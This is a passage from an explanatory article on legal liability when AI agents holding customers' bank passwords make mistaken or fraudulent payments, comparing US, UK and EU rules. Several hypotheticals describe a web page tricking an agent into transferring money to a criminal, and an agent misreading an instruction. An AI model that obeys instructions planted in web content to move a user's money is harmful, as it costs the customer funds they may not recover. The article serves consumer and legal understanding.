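Banks have written clauses like this without AI in mind. Elsewhere in the same agreement, Citi treats any access with a customer's login as authorized, no matter who uses it. Read literally, this would make customers bear the losses from every stolen password, which the Act doesn't allow. A bank's terms are therefore poor evidence of what it owes a customer, though they are good evidence of what it will say if the customer complains. An unenforceable clause can still save the bank money if customers believe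 it and never file a claim.

Financial lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. But courts may rule on few of these disputes. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and has customers waive class actions, and few people would fight a bank alone over $1,000. Regulators and state attorneys general are not parties to such agreements, so their actions may do more than customers' claims to settle who bears the loss.

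### What banks, agent companies and consumer advocates want

The banks' best argument is that they can't tell an agent's mistake from a payment the customer wanted. A bank receives a correct password and an ordinary payment order. It can't see that Paul asked for a written guarantee, and it had no say in which agent he chose or how he set it up. If it had to refund every payment that a customer later called an agent's mistake, some people would make false claims, and other customers would pay for them. Bank of America also wants a person to approve money leaving an account, which would make many of these disputes easier to resolve.

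Banks also have a financial reason to oppose outside agents. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment company Apollo, who warned that agents could move idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, so Ruth's $8,000 would earn $8 a year there and at least $264 in one of those accounts. Three of the largest banks hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year, nearly half of the banks' combined earnings. Their security concerns may still be sincere, since agents do get into accounts and make mistakes, but rules that keep out competitors' agents and exempt the bank's own deserve a close look. Colliander (2026) makes the same observation in *Bankerna* about banks that are tightening their terms while building AI assistants.

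The companies that make agents have accepted very little of the risk in their standard terms. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 offered the service "as is" and limited the company's total liability to $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. At $20 a month, the limit would be $240, less than a quarter of Paul's loss, and he would first have to show that OpenAI was liable. Anthropic's terms had a similar limit based on six months of payments, or $120 at the same price. Both sets of terms predate dots, and companies revise them often, so anyone about to connect an account should read the current section on limitation of liability, which is usually short. A company can also promise more for particular services, as the payment service Link does with its cover for some purchases.

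Some of this may change through negotiation. PYMNTS reported in October that Bank of America was writing liability rules with agent developers. Customers are not part of those talks, and an agreement between a bank and a developer could settle which company reimburses the other without promising the customer anything.

In 2024, before agents became common, the National Consumer Law Center and other groups supported a bill that would have extended the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that a criminal tricks someone into making, with the two banks involved sharing the cost. Congress did not pass it. A similar law would give Paul a much better claim in the second case, though it would have to specify that deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer. It wouldn't help with the misread guarantee, because nobody committed fraud. The argument for making designers responsible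 supports assigning losses of that kind to the agent's maker, not the bank.

Albu reports that officials think the current law may need clarification on how customers authorize autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong.

### How the UK and the EU differ

British law gives a deceived customer two possible routes to a refund. The first, which resembles the US rule, covers payments the customer did not consent to. The bank must normally refund these by the end of the next business day, and can charge the customer at most £35 if the payment involved a lost or stolen card or login. But a customer who was grossly negligent in protecting the password can lose the whole amount, an exception that US law does not have. If a British bank had warned a customer not to give the password to an agent, it would probably argue that doing so was gross negligence.

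The other route covers payments the customer did authorize. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse up to £85,000 per claim when a criminal tricks a customer into sending a bank transfer within the country. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The sending bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but neither applies if a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves from the scam. The rules don't cover card payments or payments abroad.

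If a web page deceived an agent into transferring £1,000 to a criminal in the UK, the customer could claim either that the payment was unauthorized or that it was an authorized payment caused by fraud, for which the refund would be at least £900. The second claim doesn't fit the rules exactly, because they describe a deceived customer and here only the agent was deceived. Still, a British bank can't reject the customer's case just by showing that the payment was authorized, as an American bank often can. Neither claim helps if the agent misreads an instruction and pays a genuine roofer.

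UK and EU law also allows outside companies to start payments for a customer if a regulator has authorized them. If the customer didn't authorize a payment that such a company started, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the company if it was at fault. An agent that logs in with the customer's password isn't covered by these rules, but an agent company could apply for authorization. The customer could then claim from the bank, and the bank and the agent company would dispute fault between themselves.

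The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, which now include software and AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A company can't exclude this liability in its terms, and a court can order it to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove, the court can presume one when the victim shows that it is likely.

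But the directive would not return Paul's $1,000. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy alone. A European whose defective agent deleted family photos might recover the cost of restoring them, but one whose agent emptied a bank account would have to rely on payment law or a contract claim. The directive therefore improves protection against some harms in a personal threat model, but does little about the two that people worry about most, stolen money and exposed letters.

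### What a shared password changes

Suppose a caller posing as Paul's bank tricks him into reading out his password and then takes $1,000. Under the Bureau's 2021 guidance, this is an unauthorized transfer because the caller obtained the password by fraud. If Paul reports it promptly, he loses at most $50. Now suppose he willingly gives the password to a well-known company's agent, and a web page tricks the agent into sending $1,000 to the same criminal. He may lose all of it, even though trusting the agent was more sensible than trusting the caller.

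Sharing a password with an agent can therefore weaken Paul's legal position as well as his security. Read-only access carries much less of this risk because it doesn't allow transfers that he might later have to dispute. If the agent has to pay for something, a card with a spending cap limits the amount in dispute.

Someone who has already shared a bank password with an agent can change the password to stop the agent from logging in. Ending the agent's authority to make payments on the customer's behalf also requires telling the bank, preferably in a secure message that records the date.
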